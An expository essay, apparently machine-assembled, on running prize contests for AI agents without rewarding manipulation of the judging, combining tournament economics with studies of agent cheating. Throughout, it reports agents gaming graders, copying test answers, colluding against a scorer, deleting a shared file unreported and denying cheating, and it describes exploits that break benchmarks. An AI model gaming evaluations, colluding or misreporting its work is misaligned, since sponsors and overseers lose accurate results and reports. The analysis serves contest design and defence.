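# Running competitions and bounties for AI agents without rewarding manipulation of the judging

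## What an AI agent contest consists of and where it can be gamed

A contest for AI agents is a prize competition in which AI systems do the work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. It may write code, run it, read the error messages and try again for hours. People set agents to write programs, prove theorems, forecast events or look for security holes, and whoever runs the most successful agent wins money. In February 2026 Colosseum's *Agent Hackathon*, a programming contest on the Solana blockchain, offered $50,000 for first place and barred people from writing any of the code. A contest to write fast programs for graphics chips at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, drew 245 submissions and had a category for entries that agents had built alone, as Kamahori, Gao and colleagues report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel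 Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (2026). Such speed is valuable to chip makers, and AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) announced a pool of $1.1 million for developers who could make open AI models run faster on the company's hardware.

A sponsor who pays this way can buy a result without knowing beforehand who can produce it. But the sponsor seldom sees directly how good an entry is, so someone or something has to measure it, and payment depends on that measurement. An entrant can therefore win by doing better work or by manipulating the measurement.

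### The parts of a contest

The sponsor sets the rules, describes the task and pays the prizes. Contestants, which may be agents or people, submit entries. A judge, which may be a test program, an AI model, a person or a panel, scores each entry, and the scores determine who wins the prizes. In Colosseum's contest, agents had from 2 to 13 February to register, form teams and submit their software. Public votes made popular projects more visible, and a panel picked the winners. Some sponsors let the contestants do the judging. In Circle's *OpenClaw USDC Hackathon on Moltbook* (2026), agents competing for shares of $30,000 voted on one another's projects.

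An entry's quality is how well it does what the sponsor wants. The judge gives the entry a score, which may not match its quality. Manipulation is effort that raises a contestant's score or rank without raising quality.

GPU MODE, a community of graphics-chip programmers, ran a contest for the fastest program to decompose batches of matrices. msuiche's *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes an entry that briefly led with a time of 1.2 milliseconds. The timer worked properly, but the entry relied on a cached result, so the decomposition never ran during the timed period. The fastest version without a cache that msuiche had validated took about 29.9 milliseconds. A human contestant could use the same trick as an agent.

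Evaluators of AI models draw nearly the same distinction. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it. In their logs, some models found the solution instead of working it out, for instance by searching the web for published walkthroughs. Others gamed the grader by switching off the checks inside a program they had to repair, or by crashing a server when the task was to exploit one particular flaw in it. On the security benchmark where agents crashed servers, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success achieved this way. On two other benchmarks the figure was 0.3% or less.

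NIST's *Background*, from the US standards institute that houses the center, bases this definition on the evaluator's intent rather than the model's, so it doesn't matter whether the agent knew better. It adds that a loophole in effect penalizes models that keep to the spirit of the task. In a contest with a cash prize, the honest entrant loses the money. The definition also helps sponsors, who can void an entry without first determining what an AI system understood.

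### Paying by place, by result or by pass mark

A rank-order tournament pays entrants by place, regardless of the size of their scores. Colosseum paid $50,000 for first place and $30,000 for second, and the $20,000 difference would have been the same whether the winner led by a little or a lot. Because only rank counts, a contestant benefits as much from a rival's low score as from its own high score.

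A bounty pays for each result that meets a stated standard, regardless of how others do. If a software firm pays $500 for every security hole that its engineers can reproduce, someone who finds six gets $3,000. Participants therefore have less reason to harm rivals, but more reason to submit many reports of things that only look like security holes.

With a pass mark, every entrant who reaches a fixed level gets the same reward, such as $200 for any agent that solves 90 of 100 problems. An agent that solves 99 gets no more, and one that solves 89 gets nothing, so manipulation is worth most to an entrant just below the line. Sumo wrestling has such a line at the eighth win of a tournament. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021), a study of flawed rules in sport, cites Duggan and Levitt's finding that wrestlers approaching eight wins coordinate their fights. That evidence is about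 people, but the rule creates the same jump in payoff for any contestant.

### A $10,000 example

Suppose a sponsor offers $10,000 for the fastest program that correctly does a fixed job, such as sorting a very large file. Ten equally able agents enter, each from a different operator, and the winner gets the whole prize. Hidden tests, which no contestant can see before the result is final, check each program's answers and time it. An AI reviewer then reads the code and may disqualify an entry. If everyone plays fair, each entry has a one in ten chance of winning, so it is worth $1,000 on average before costs.

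An agent in this contest has four routes to a prize it does not deserve.

- It can raise its own score. The program might recognize the kind of file that the tests use and return an answer prepared in advance, or do part of the work before the clock starts.
- It can influence the judge. A comment in the code might assure the AI reviewer that an expert has already approved the program.
- It can harm rivals, which economists call sabotage. If all ten share one queue for trial runs, a contestant can flood the queue and leave the others little time to test.
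- It can agree with rivals, or with the judge, at the sponsor's expense. This is collusion. The ten might settle on a modest effort all round and split the money, so that the sponsor pays $10,000 for a slow program.

Most ways of gaming an AI agent contest are familiar from sport. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* cites a 2003 article by Preston and Szymanski that discusses doping, sabotage and match fixing, which correspond to raising one's own score, harming rivals and colluding with them. The remaining way is to influence the judge, which is much easier when the judge reads text and forms an opinion about it than when a stopwatch decides the result. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes collusion among roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which worked together against an automated scorer although OpenAI had meant to keep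 them apart.

### How agents differ from human contestants

An operator can enter a contest ten times by starting nine more copies of its agent and paying for the computing time, whereas a person would need nine accomplices or nine false names. Suppose one of the ten operators in the $10,000 contest does this and registers the copies as if they were independent. It now holds ten of the 19 entries, and its chance of winning rises from 10% to about 53%. Its average winnings rise from $1,000 to about $5,260, while each honest rival's fall to about $530. The sponsor gets little beyond some extra attempts by the same agent. These figures assume that chance affects each copy separately. Copies of one agent will tend to write similar programs, so the real advantage should be smaller.

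Even honest, unconnected operators may enter very similar agents. The team that Kamahori and colleagues describe won one category at MLSys and placed in two others. It used two commercial coding agents interchangeably, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which any other team can also buy. Ten entries may therefore rest on two or three underlying models with the same habits and blind spots, and if one agent finds a loophole, the others are likely to find it too. The AI reviewer may also be a copy of a model that wrote some of the entries.

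Agents can also make many attempts. *Auto-research with codex*, by sankalp, describes another GPU MODE contest, in which the organizers supplied a command-line tool that agents could use to test, time and submit programs. They allowed practically unlimited submissions as long as contestants spaced them out, and the checker reported results separately for each size of problem. sankalp set an agent to work in a loop and ended with a program 232 times faster than the starting point. Such frequent, detailed feedback is a large part of why agents do well at these tasks, but it is just as useful for finding out, through repeated submissions, what the checker fails to test.

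Finally, an agent has no money or career to lose if it cheats, whereas a human programmer risks a fine, a ban and their reputation. The agent's operator can enter a fresh copy the next day. An agent can't be paid, either. *Artificial Effort* (2026), which tested whether language models respond to an offer of money for each correct answer, had to make the offer with no actual reward behind it.

### What a prize can move

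Prize money goes to the operator, the person or firm that runs an agent and enters it in a contest. In Colosseum's contest, each agent received a link on registering, and its human operator had to use the link to connect a digital wallet before receiving any prize. A prize can therefore change the operator's decisions, such as which model to use, what instructions to write, how much computing time to buy and how carefully to check the result. The agent acts on its training and those instructions, so the prize affects its behavior only through the operator's decisions.

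Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, study a human version of this arrangement. In their model, two teams compete, each with a contestant who does the work and a manager who does none but gets a share of the prize, much like an athlete and a coach. Both say whether they want the team to cheat, and a random draw decides whose choice applies. An audit catches a cheating team with a fixed probability, and the rules divide the fine between contestant and manager. In a laboratory experiment with people, shifting part of the fine to the manager reduced cheating when fines were high. When fines were low, it made no clear difference, although the theory had predicted that it would increase cheating.

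How much of this carries over to agents depends on the contestant's share of the prize, which Wu and Bayer call *r*. When neither team cheats, or both do, each contestant's effort in equilibrium is worth

*e* = *r*/4

of the total prize. A contestant who keeps 80% of the winnings puts in effort worth 20% of the prize. For an AI agent *r* is zero, and the formula predicts that it will not work at all. Agents plainly do work, so their effort must come from somewhere other than the prize. The manager's side of the model fits an operator fairly well, then, and the contestant's side does not fit an agent. Findings about how people respond to prizes and fines are a better guide to operators than to the systems they run.

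An operator or organizer may even have to tell an agent to try to win. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran poker matches between language models and told each model to maximize its expected winnings. They reasoned that without this instruction, a model might play cautiously to protect its chips, or even play to entertain. An agent's circumstances also affect how it plays. *principled interpretability of reward hacking* reports preliminary experiments in which the older models GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, playing tic-tac-toe and chess against a computer, cheated less when they had a workable honest alternative.

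Telling an agent not to cheat usually helps, but it doesn't always work. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated at a rate of 33.0% when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and an anti-cheating prompt made cheating worse in four models. An operator can therefore submit a manipulated entry in good faith. Penalizing operators may still help in such cases, because it gives them a reason to read what their agents have produced.

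### How often agents cheat with no prize at stake

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up opened to the public in December 2026, lists current cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

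| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

Small differences in this table mean little because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom scores is more meaningful.

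In Faisal's account of the test, cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, assigned to free space in a storage area shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This is bad conduct, but it differs from deceiving a judge, so the cheating rates cover more than manipulation of a contest's judging.

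The agents also had no prize to win. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes so far, but to participants who attack AI models in its public competitions. The rates show what models do by default, and a contest could raise or lower them. An operator competing for $10,000 might forbid cheating, or might pick the model that cheats best. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) also reports cheating by default. The UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on security tasks, and most of them would not admit it when asked.

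Even a low rate of cheating matters when ten agents compete for a single $10,000 prize, because one cheat that the hidden tests and the reviewer both miss is enough to send the whole prize to the wrong operator. If each agent cheated independently 4.1% of the time, the chance of at least one cheat among the ten would be 1 − 0.959¹⁰, or about 34%. At a rate of 0.8% the chance would be about 8%, and at 62.8% at least one cheat would be nearly certain.

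## How a prize pays for effort and for manipulation at once

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, proposed an explanation for why a vice-president's salary can triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skills don't triple in a day. They argued that the president's salary is a prize, and that people lower down work harder because they might win it. Their model of such a contest has only two contestants and no cheating, but adding one term shows how the same prize affects manipulation.

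### Two contestants and one prize

Each contestant produces an output *q*, which is the sum of effort and luck:

*q* = *e* + *ε*

Each contestant chooses an effort *e*, measured in the points it adds to the output. Luck, *ε*, averages zero, and neither contestant controls it. The better output wins *W*₁ and the other gets *W*₂. Effort costs *C*(*e*), and each additional point costs more than the last.

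Contestant 1 wins if its lead in effort is greater than its rival's lead in luck. Write the probability of this as *G*(*e*₁ − *e*₂), where *G* is the cumulative distribution of the luck difference, *ε*₂ − *ε*₁. Contestant 1 can then expect

*W*₂ + (*W*₁ − *W*₂) · *G*(*e*₁ − *e*₂) − *C*(*e*₁)

Both contestants are sure of at least *W*₂, so they compete only for the prize spread, *W*₁ − *W*₂. One more point of effort raises contestant 1's chance of winning by *g*(*e*₁ − *e*₂), where *g* is the slope of *G*, or the density of the luck difference. Effort is worth adding as long as this gain, multiplied by the spread, exceeds its cost. Two contestants with the same costs will choose the same effort, so the gap between them is zero and each works until

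(*W*₁ − *W*₂) · *g*(0) = *C*′(*e*)

The left side is what the next point of effort earns, and the right side is what that point costs. If *g*(0) is 0.01, one more point raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. With a spread of $10,000, that is worth $100, so each contestant stops when the next point would cost more than $100.

An extra point of effort changes the result only if the two contestants would otherwise have almost tied. The more luck varies, the rarer near ties become, and the less a contestant gains by working harder. If each contestant's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then *g*(0) = 1/(2*σ*√π), so doubling *σ* halves the incentive. A *g*(0) of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 28 points. Lazear and Rosen point out that a stable pair of effort levels may not exist unless chance plays a significant part. When the slightly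 better entry always wins, each contestant wants to do slightly more than the other, until one of them is better off giving up.

Only the spread between prizes affects effort. Prizes of $15,000 and $5,000 produce the same effort as prizes of $10,000 and $0, although they cost the sponsor twice as much. The level of the prizes affects whether contestants enter.

### Adding manipulation

The judge ranks contestants by score, which manipulation can raise as well as effort. Let *m* be the number of points that manipulation adds:

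score = *e* + *m* + *ε*

Suppose that effort costs *c*·*e*²/2 and manipulation costs *k*·*m*²/2, where *c* and *k* determine how steeply each cost rises. A point of score is worth the same to the contestant however it came about, so

*c*·*e* = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) · *g*(0) = *k*·*m*

and therefore

*m*/*e* = *c*/*k*

The prize cancels out of the last equation, so a larger prize increases effort and manipulation by the same proportion. In this model, the sponsor can improve the ratio of effort to manipulation only by making manipulation harder relative to effort, for instance by checking entries more closely. The table shows the results for *g*(0) = 0.01 and *c* = 5.

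| Prize spread | *k* | Effort *e* | Manipulation *m* | Manipulation as a share of *e* + *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| $20,000 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| $10,000 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 9% |

In the first row, each contestant spends $1,000 on effort and $500 on manipulation. The manipulation gains neither of them anything, because it raises both scores by ten points and each still wins half the time. But if one contestant stops manipulating while the other continues, it saves $500 and its chance of winning falls to about 40%, which costs it nearly $1,000 in expected winnings. The same logic applies to harming a rival, since that widens the gap between the scores just as well.

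The proportion stays constant only if improving quality and manipulating scores get harder along the same kind of curve. If the difficulty of improving quality rises faster than the difficulty of manipulating scores, a bigger prize shifts the mix toward manipulation. Differences in ability can shift it toward useful effort. In the model in *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), concentrating the prize money on the top places increases useful effort.

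Wu and Bayer model cheating as multiplying the effect of a contestant's effort, and they also find that the advantage cancels out when both sides cheat. When only one side cheats, both work less, because the cheater needs less effort to stay ahead and the honest contestant has less hope of catching up. If cheating doubles the effect of effort, for example, then under their formula each contestant's effort is 22% of its share of the prize, down from 25%.

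### Work that the score leaves out

The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model produce only one thing, but most jobs have several parts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure some of those parts better than others. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills that appear in exams and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speech. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating.

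In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tasks can compete for a worker's attention. If the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, and the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for that task is

*α*₁ = *B*₁ − *B*₂ · (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ is what the employer gains from one more unit of the measured task, and *B*₂ is what the employer gains from one more unit of the unmeasured task. The fraction *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work.

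Suppose a sponsor gains $100 from each point of a program's speed and $60 from each point of its readability, but can measure only speed. If each extra point of speed lowers readability by half a point, the sponsor should pay $70 a point, which is the $100 gain minus $30 in lost readability. If it lowers readability by two points, the loss is $120, so each point of speed leaves the sponsor $20 worse off even before any payment, and the sponsor does better to pay nothing for speed.

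Holmstrom and Milgrom make their strongest case for weak incentives with a contract for work on a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worth nothing. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all of the builder's attention to speed. A fixed fee is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This result depends on people being willing to do a moderate amount of work without a bonus and not caring much how they divide it. An AI agent will also work without a bonus, but its operator still has to pay for the computing. A sponsor who followed this advice would pay operators a flat fee to cover this cost and keep the prize small.

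Weak incentives also make sense when contestants can manipulate the judging, because manipulation wastes resources and the employer has to weigh this waste against the useful work that pay brings out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote. Contestants won't keep entering unless their winnings cover their costs, so in the long run the sponsor pays for their manipulation too. Suppose each point of a contestant's quality is worth $150 to the sponsor. Without manipulation, the best spread in the two-contestant example would be $15,000, because that spread would make contestants work until the next point cost them exactly $150.

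With *k* = 10, the best spread is only $10,000. Raising it to $15,000 would increase each contestant's effort from 20 to 30, which is worth $1,500 to the sponsor. But each contestant would spend $1,875 more, $1,250 of it on effort and $625 on manipulation. In general, the sponsor should multiply the spread that would be best without manipulation by *k*/(*k* + *c*), which is two-thirds here. With *k* = 50 the factor is 91%, so a sponsor who makes manipulation harder can also offer a larger spread.

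Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument to AI agents with a limited computing budget. They assume that an agent gives each aspect of quality a weight somewhere between its true importance and its reward in the evaluation. If the evaluation leaves an aspect out, its reward is zero, so its weight falls below its true importance. Suppose two aspects are equally important, the agent has a budget of 100 units, and results on each aspect grow with the square root of the units spent on it. An even split would be best. But if the evaluation rewards only the first aspect, at its true importance, and the agent's weights are halfway between true importance and reward, the agent spends 80 units on the first aspect and 20 on the second.

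Wang and Huang's proof holds if the evaluation has any influence at all, so it establishes that some neglect will occur, but not how much. They also argue that neglect gets worse as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. How serious this is depends on how many of those pairs produce something new to check, which they assume to be a constant fraction.

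### Paying by rank or by score

Paying $100 for each point of score rewards an extra point as much as the $10,000 tournament does, so contestants would again choose 20 points of effort and ten of manipulation. Replacing a tournament with pay by score doesn't improve that mix. Lazear and Rosen showed that tournaments, pay by score and a suitable pass mark are equally efficient for people who don't mind risk. The choice between them depends on what the sponsor can measure cheaply and where the measurement errors come from.

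A tournament pays by rank, which cancels errors that affect every contestant equally. If the test machine runs slowly one afternoon, every program takes longer, but the fastest still comes first. Let *σ*ᵨ² be the variance of such shared errors and *σ*ᵥ² the variance of each contestant's own luck. Pay by score exposes a contestant to a variance of *σ*ᵥ² + *σ*ᵨ², and pay by rank to 2*σ*ᵥ², because the shared errors drop out and the rival's luck is added. Rank is therefore the less noisy measure when shared errors vary more than individual luck. A tournament also suits work that a judge can rank but can't score, such as mathematical proofs judged on clarity. In Lazear and Rosen's business examples, companies pay salespeople by output, which is easy to count, and let executives compete for promotion.

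An exploit that every contestant uses is a kind of shared error. If it adds ten points to every score, the ranking in a tournament stays the same, but a sponsor who pays $100 a point pays each contestant $1,000 for points that reflect no useful work. If only one contestant finds the exploit, however, the tournament may award that contestant the whole prize.

Paying by score or against a fixed standard works better than a tournament when output is easy to measure and shared errors are small, because a rival's luck only adds noise. Tournaments also work badly between unequal contestants. If one of the two has a head start of 40 points, perhaps from a better model, near ties become rarer (the relevant density falls from 0.01 to about 0.006), and both contestants cut their effort from 20 to 12 and their manipulation from ten to six. Entering a tournament is also risky, and a large firm can absorb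 the loss of an entry fee and a month of computing more easily than a student can. In Lazear and Rosen's worked examples, people with more outside income preferred the contest over a wider range of luck than poorer people did.

### Who makes the effort when an agent competes

In these models, whoever bears the cost of effort also decides how much effort to make. For an AI agent, that cost is computing, which the operator pays for. *Artificial Effort* calculates it as the price per token times the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Across eight simple tasks with 20 runs each, a small model answered 78% correctly at an average cost of $0.03 per task. The two most accurate models reached 82.5% for just under $0.25. The last few points of accuracy therefore cost several times as much as all the earlier points, which fits the assumption that effort gets more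 expensive as it rises.

The study's offers of money to the 23 models had no detectable effect. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried prizes that might motivate a model more than money. They first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and found consistent preferences. Then they gave the models writing tasks, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

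AI judges compared the texts without being told about the prizes. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons against texts written for a less preferred one, which is no better than chance. Texts written under a direct instruction to do well won 76.8% against texts written without it. Some of that gain may reflect length rather than quality, since the instruction also made most kinds of text longer and the judges tended to favor longer texts. Still, only the instruction clearly changed the work, and in a contest the operator writes the instructions.

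When an operator passes the pressure to win on to an agent, the agent may exploit the test. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks and left the answers to a public test where the agents could read them. After each round, the researchers told the agent its score on that test and demanded a better one. A second, hidden test measured real improvement. Of 1,326 runs, 403 included an exploit, usually copying the public answers or training on them.

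Chen and colleagues then varied the tone of the messages, with 12 runs at each level. The first exploit came in round 20 on average with mild encouragement and in round 4 with insistent demands. Hidden results fell from 0.92 to 0.33 on a relative scale from zero to one. With abusive messages the exploit came later, in round 12, but the hidden results were no better.

In the two-contestant model, more pressure increases both effort and manipulation, but these agents manipulated sooner and did worse work. One reason is that many stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, so manipulation replaced effort, much as measured work displaces unmeasured work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The evidence comes from a few older AI models on three tasks, and the answers were easy for the agents to see.

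The model treats manipulation, *m*, as something a contestant chooses to spend extra resources on, but an operator who only demands a higher score may get manipulation without asking for it. Avoiding it took little effort in this experiment. One explicit ban on using the public answers reduced the number of runs with an exploit from 12 out of 12 to one. The operator still has to want an honest entry enough to write the ban and check that the agent obeyed it.

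### When finding an exploit is the main cost

The formula *k*·*m*²/2 assumes that the cost of manipulation rises gradually with the amount. Often, though, nearly all of the cost is in finding an exploit, and reusing it costs almost nothing. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for weaknesses in tests of AI agents and writes working exploits. It found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the system's exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving any task. For one programming benchmark, a nine-line file was enough, while an honest contestant would have to pay for computing on each of the 500 tasks.

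A fixed cost turns a smooth choice into a threshold. Go back to the two contestants and suppose that an exploit costs $4,000 to find, adds 30 points to the score, and costs nothing to use. If effort stays the same, those 30 points raise the finder's chance of winning from 50% to about 77%. The search pays off when

0.274 · (*W*₁ − *W*₂) > $4,000

which means at any spread above roughly $14,600. At $14,000 neither contestant looks for the exploit, and manipulation is zero. At $15,000 both look for it, and manipulation jumps to 30 points each. The size of the prize now matters for the mix, and a sponsor who keeps it below the threshold gets honest entries. If only one contestant knows of the exploit, effort also suffers. At a spread of $20,000, both sides would cut their effort from 40 points to about 30, since near ties would be rarer.

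Reuse greatly lowers the prize spread needed to make an exploit worthwhile. An operator who can use the same exploit in 20 contests with the same checker needs to recover only $200 from each, which takes a spread of about $730. Many small prizes can therefore tempt an operator as much as one large prize. If someone publishes the exploit, everyone else can use it without paying to find it.

Wang and colleagues also found many flaws that an attacker would have to exploit task by task, and the original formula, with its gradually rising cost, describes these better. Their study doesn't report what a search costs, so the $4,000 is only an illustration. Their system was designed to break the benchmarks, so its success shows what a determined operator could do rather than what operators in contests usually do.

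Making a reusable exploit harder to use does little good unless the sponsor makes it much harder. The sponsor has to make exploits harder to find, or change the checker often enough that an operator must search again. Wang and colleagues tested how well repairs do this. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but the system found new ones when it searched the patched benchmarks. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs to begin with, such as a strict separation between the agent and the checker, and three rounds of repairs brought the share below 10% on each. Where the agent and the checker ran in the same process, an attacker could easily get around the patch.

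## How many prizes, how large, and for how many entrants

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a competition should divide £100 between its first and second prizes. He proposed a ratio of three to one but never stated what the prizes were meant to achieve. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2000) assume a sponsor who has a fixed prize budget and wants to maximize the total effort of all entrants.

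### One prize or several

Moldovanu and Sela's model has at least three contestants. Each knows its own ability but only the distribution of its rivals' abilities. The contestant who puts in the most effort wins first prize, the next wins second prize, and luck doesn't affect the ranking. Contestants can't recover their effort if they lose, and the same amount of effort is less of a burden for abler contestants.

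Moving $1 from the first prize to the second discourages the strongest contestants, who are most likely to win, and encourages weaker ones, who have a more realistic hope of coming second. Moldovanu and Sela proved that if contestants' costs rise in proportion to effort, or more slowly, the effort lost from the strongest always outweighs the effort gained from the weaker ones, whatever the distribution of abilities. In that case, the sponsor should put all the money into one prize.

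The answer can change if each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The strongest contestants are then already working hard enough that a smaller first prize reduces their effort only a little, while weaker contestants can easily do more. In one worked example, the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, and three contestants have abilities spread evenly over a range in which the weakest bears twice the burden of the strongest for the same effort. The best split is about 63% of the prize money for first place and 37% for second.

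By Moldovanu and Sela's formulas, however, this division raises total effort by only about 4% compared with a single prize, and it lowers the winner's expected effort by about 12%. They had in mind sponsors who want to stimulate a whole field, or professors who want the whole class to study. Sponsors who will use only the winning program care about the best entry, so a single prize works better for them even in this example.

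*From monopoly to competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2025) reviews other models, most of which also favor a single prize. One exception is when contestants value each extra dollar less than the one before, as a student might. They put in the most effort when everyone except the last-placed contestant gets an equal prize. Deng and colleagues also asked whether sponsors who compete for entrants should offer easier contests with more prizes. A single prize remains a stable choice for every sponsor when contestants are equally able, but not always when their abilities differ. When contestants can also choose how risky an approach to take, a single prize maximizes effort even for many cost curves that would otherwise call for several, as Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin prove in *Choosing your own luck* (2023).

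### When a larger prize improves the work

None of these results allows for manipulation. Qiu and colleagues come closer by splitting effort into two kinds. Creative effort, *a*, is work that takes judgment, such as designing a new method. Mechanistic effort, *b*, is routine work that anyone can do by following rules, such as trying hundreds of settings for a standard program. A contestant with ability *θ* achieves an average performance of

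*μ* = *ν*(*a*, *θ*) + *ξ*(*b*; *γ*)

Ability raises only the return on creative effort, and AI capability, *γ*, raises only the return on mechanistic effort. Both kinds of effort have diminishing returns. The sponsor wants creative effort but sees only performance.

Qiu and colleagues compare the contest with the same people working without prizes, for a reputation or salary that grows with their performance. They call it "performance manipulation" when the contest makes someone do more mechanistic work but not more creative work. The term includes work that raises quality as well as the score, since tuning a program often improves it.

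Without prizes, the least able people do only routine work, because even their first hour of creative work would gain them less than another hour of routine work. A contest makes everyone aim for a higher performance. People below a certain ability respond only by adding routine work, and they are the manipulators. People just above that ability, who would otherwise have done only routine work, begin to do some creative work too, and people of middling ability do more of both.

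A larger reward for each step up in rank lowers the threshold, and the proof has two parts. Better performance raises a contestant's chance of finishing in any given place or higher, so if every step up pays more, everyone aims higher. But the more routine work people do, the less the next hour of it adds, until creative work pays better even for someone of modest ability. In one example performance is *θa* + *γ*√*b*, and creative work becomes worthwhile once

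*θ* > *γ*²/(2*μ*)

When AI capability, *γ*, is 2, creative effort is worthwhile for someone aiming for a performance of 4 only if their ability is above 0.5. Aiming for 8 lowers that threshold to 0.25. If *γ* rises to 4, the threshold for someone aiming for 4 rises to 2. When AI is capable enough, nobody finds creative effort worthwhile, and performance no longer reveals who is able.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that sponsors should skew prizes more heavily toward the top, but their theorem supports a narrower claim. It defines one set of prizes as more skewed than another only if every gap between neighboring places is at least as large. Prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are therefore more skewed than 6, 5, 4 and 3. Suppose a sponsor with three contestants replaces prizes of $6,000 and $4,000 with a single prize of $10,000. The gap between first and second grows from $2,000 to $10,000, but the gap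 between second and third shrinks from $4,000 to nothing, so the theorem doesn't rank the two. If last place gets nothing, the theorem doesn't rank any two ways of dividing the same purse, though it does support spending more on the prizes.

The result also holds only if routine work has diminishing returns. In another of the paper's examples, performance is *θa* + *γb*, so routine work never becomes less productive. Anyone whose ability is below *γ* does only routine work, however large the prize.

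The evidence comes from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform. Qiu and colleagues collected nearly 1,500 programs that contestants had shared publicly. The contestants were people, and they competed before the release of ChatGPT. A language model divided each program into separate techniques and labeled each one creative or mechanistic. For example, taking the logarithm of a variable was mechanistic, while extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names as a clue to their age and status was creative. A stronger model rechecked the techniques labeled creative and agreed on only 63.2% of them, so the measure is rough. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers used the stronger model's label.

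| Average per program | Experts | Non-experts | Difference within the same contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative techniques | 1.87 | 0.85 | 0.41 (standard error 0.17) |
| Mechanistic techniques | 15.95 | 12.92 | −0.07 (standard error 0.72) |

Experts used more than twice as many creative techniques as non-experts overall, but the gap was less than half as large within the same contest. Experts' final scores were 3.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Each creative technique was associated with 0.86 more points, and each mechanistic technique with 0.05 more. For experts, each creative technique was associated with a further 0.44 points, although that estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

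These figures fit the idea that ability helps mainly through creative work. But the regressions don't compare contests with different prizes, so they don't test the advice about skewed prizes. Expert status is also an imperfect sign of ability, because Kaggle also awards it for the popularity of a person's shared programs.

### When a larger prize increases cheating

*Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011) studies contests in which cheaters risk being caught. As Wu and Bayer describe the model, two equal contestants choose how much effort to make and whether to cheat, and the sponsor may audit them. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (Gilpatric and Stowe, 2010) simplifies the choice to cheating or not, and assumes that cheating adds a fixed amount to a contestant's average output.

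A small calculation shows how the prize matters in such a setting. Take two equal contestants and a cheat that raises the chance of beating an honest rival from 50% to 77.4%. The sponsor audits a contestant with probability *p*, and an audit always exposes the cheat. The cheater then loses the contest and pays a fine *F*. Against an honest rival, cheating pays if

(*W*₁ − *W*₂) · [0.774 · (1 − *p*) − 0.5] > *p* · *F*

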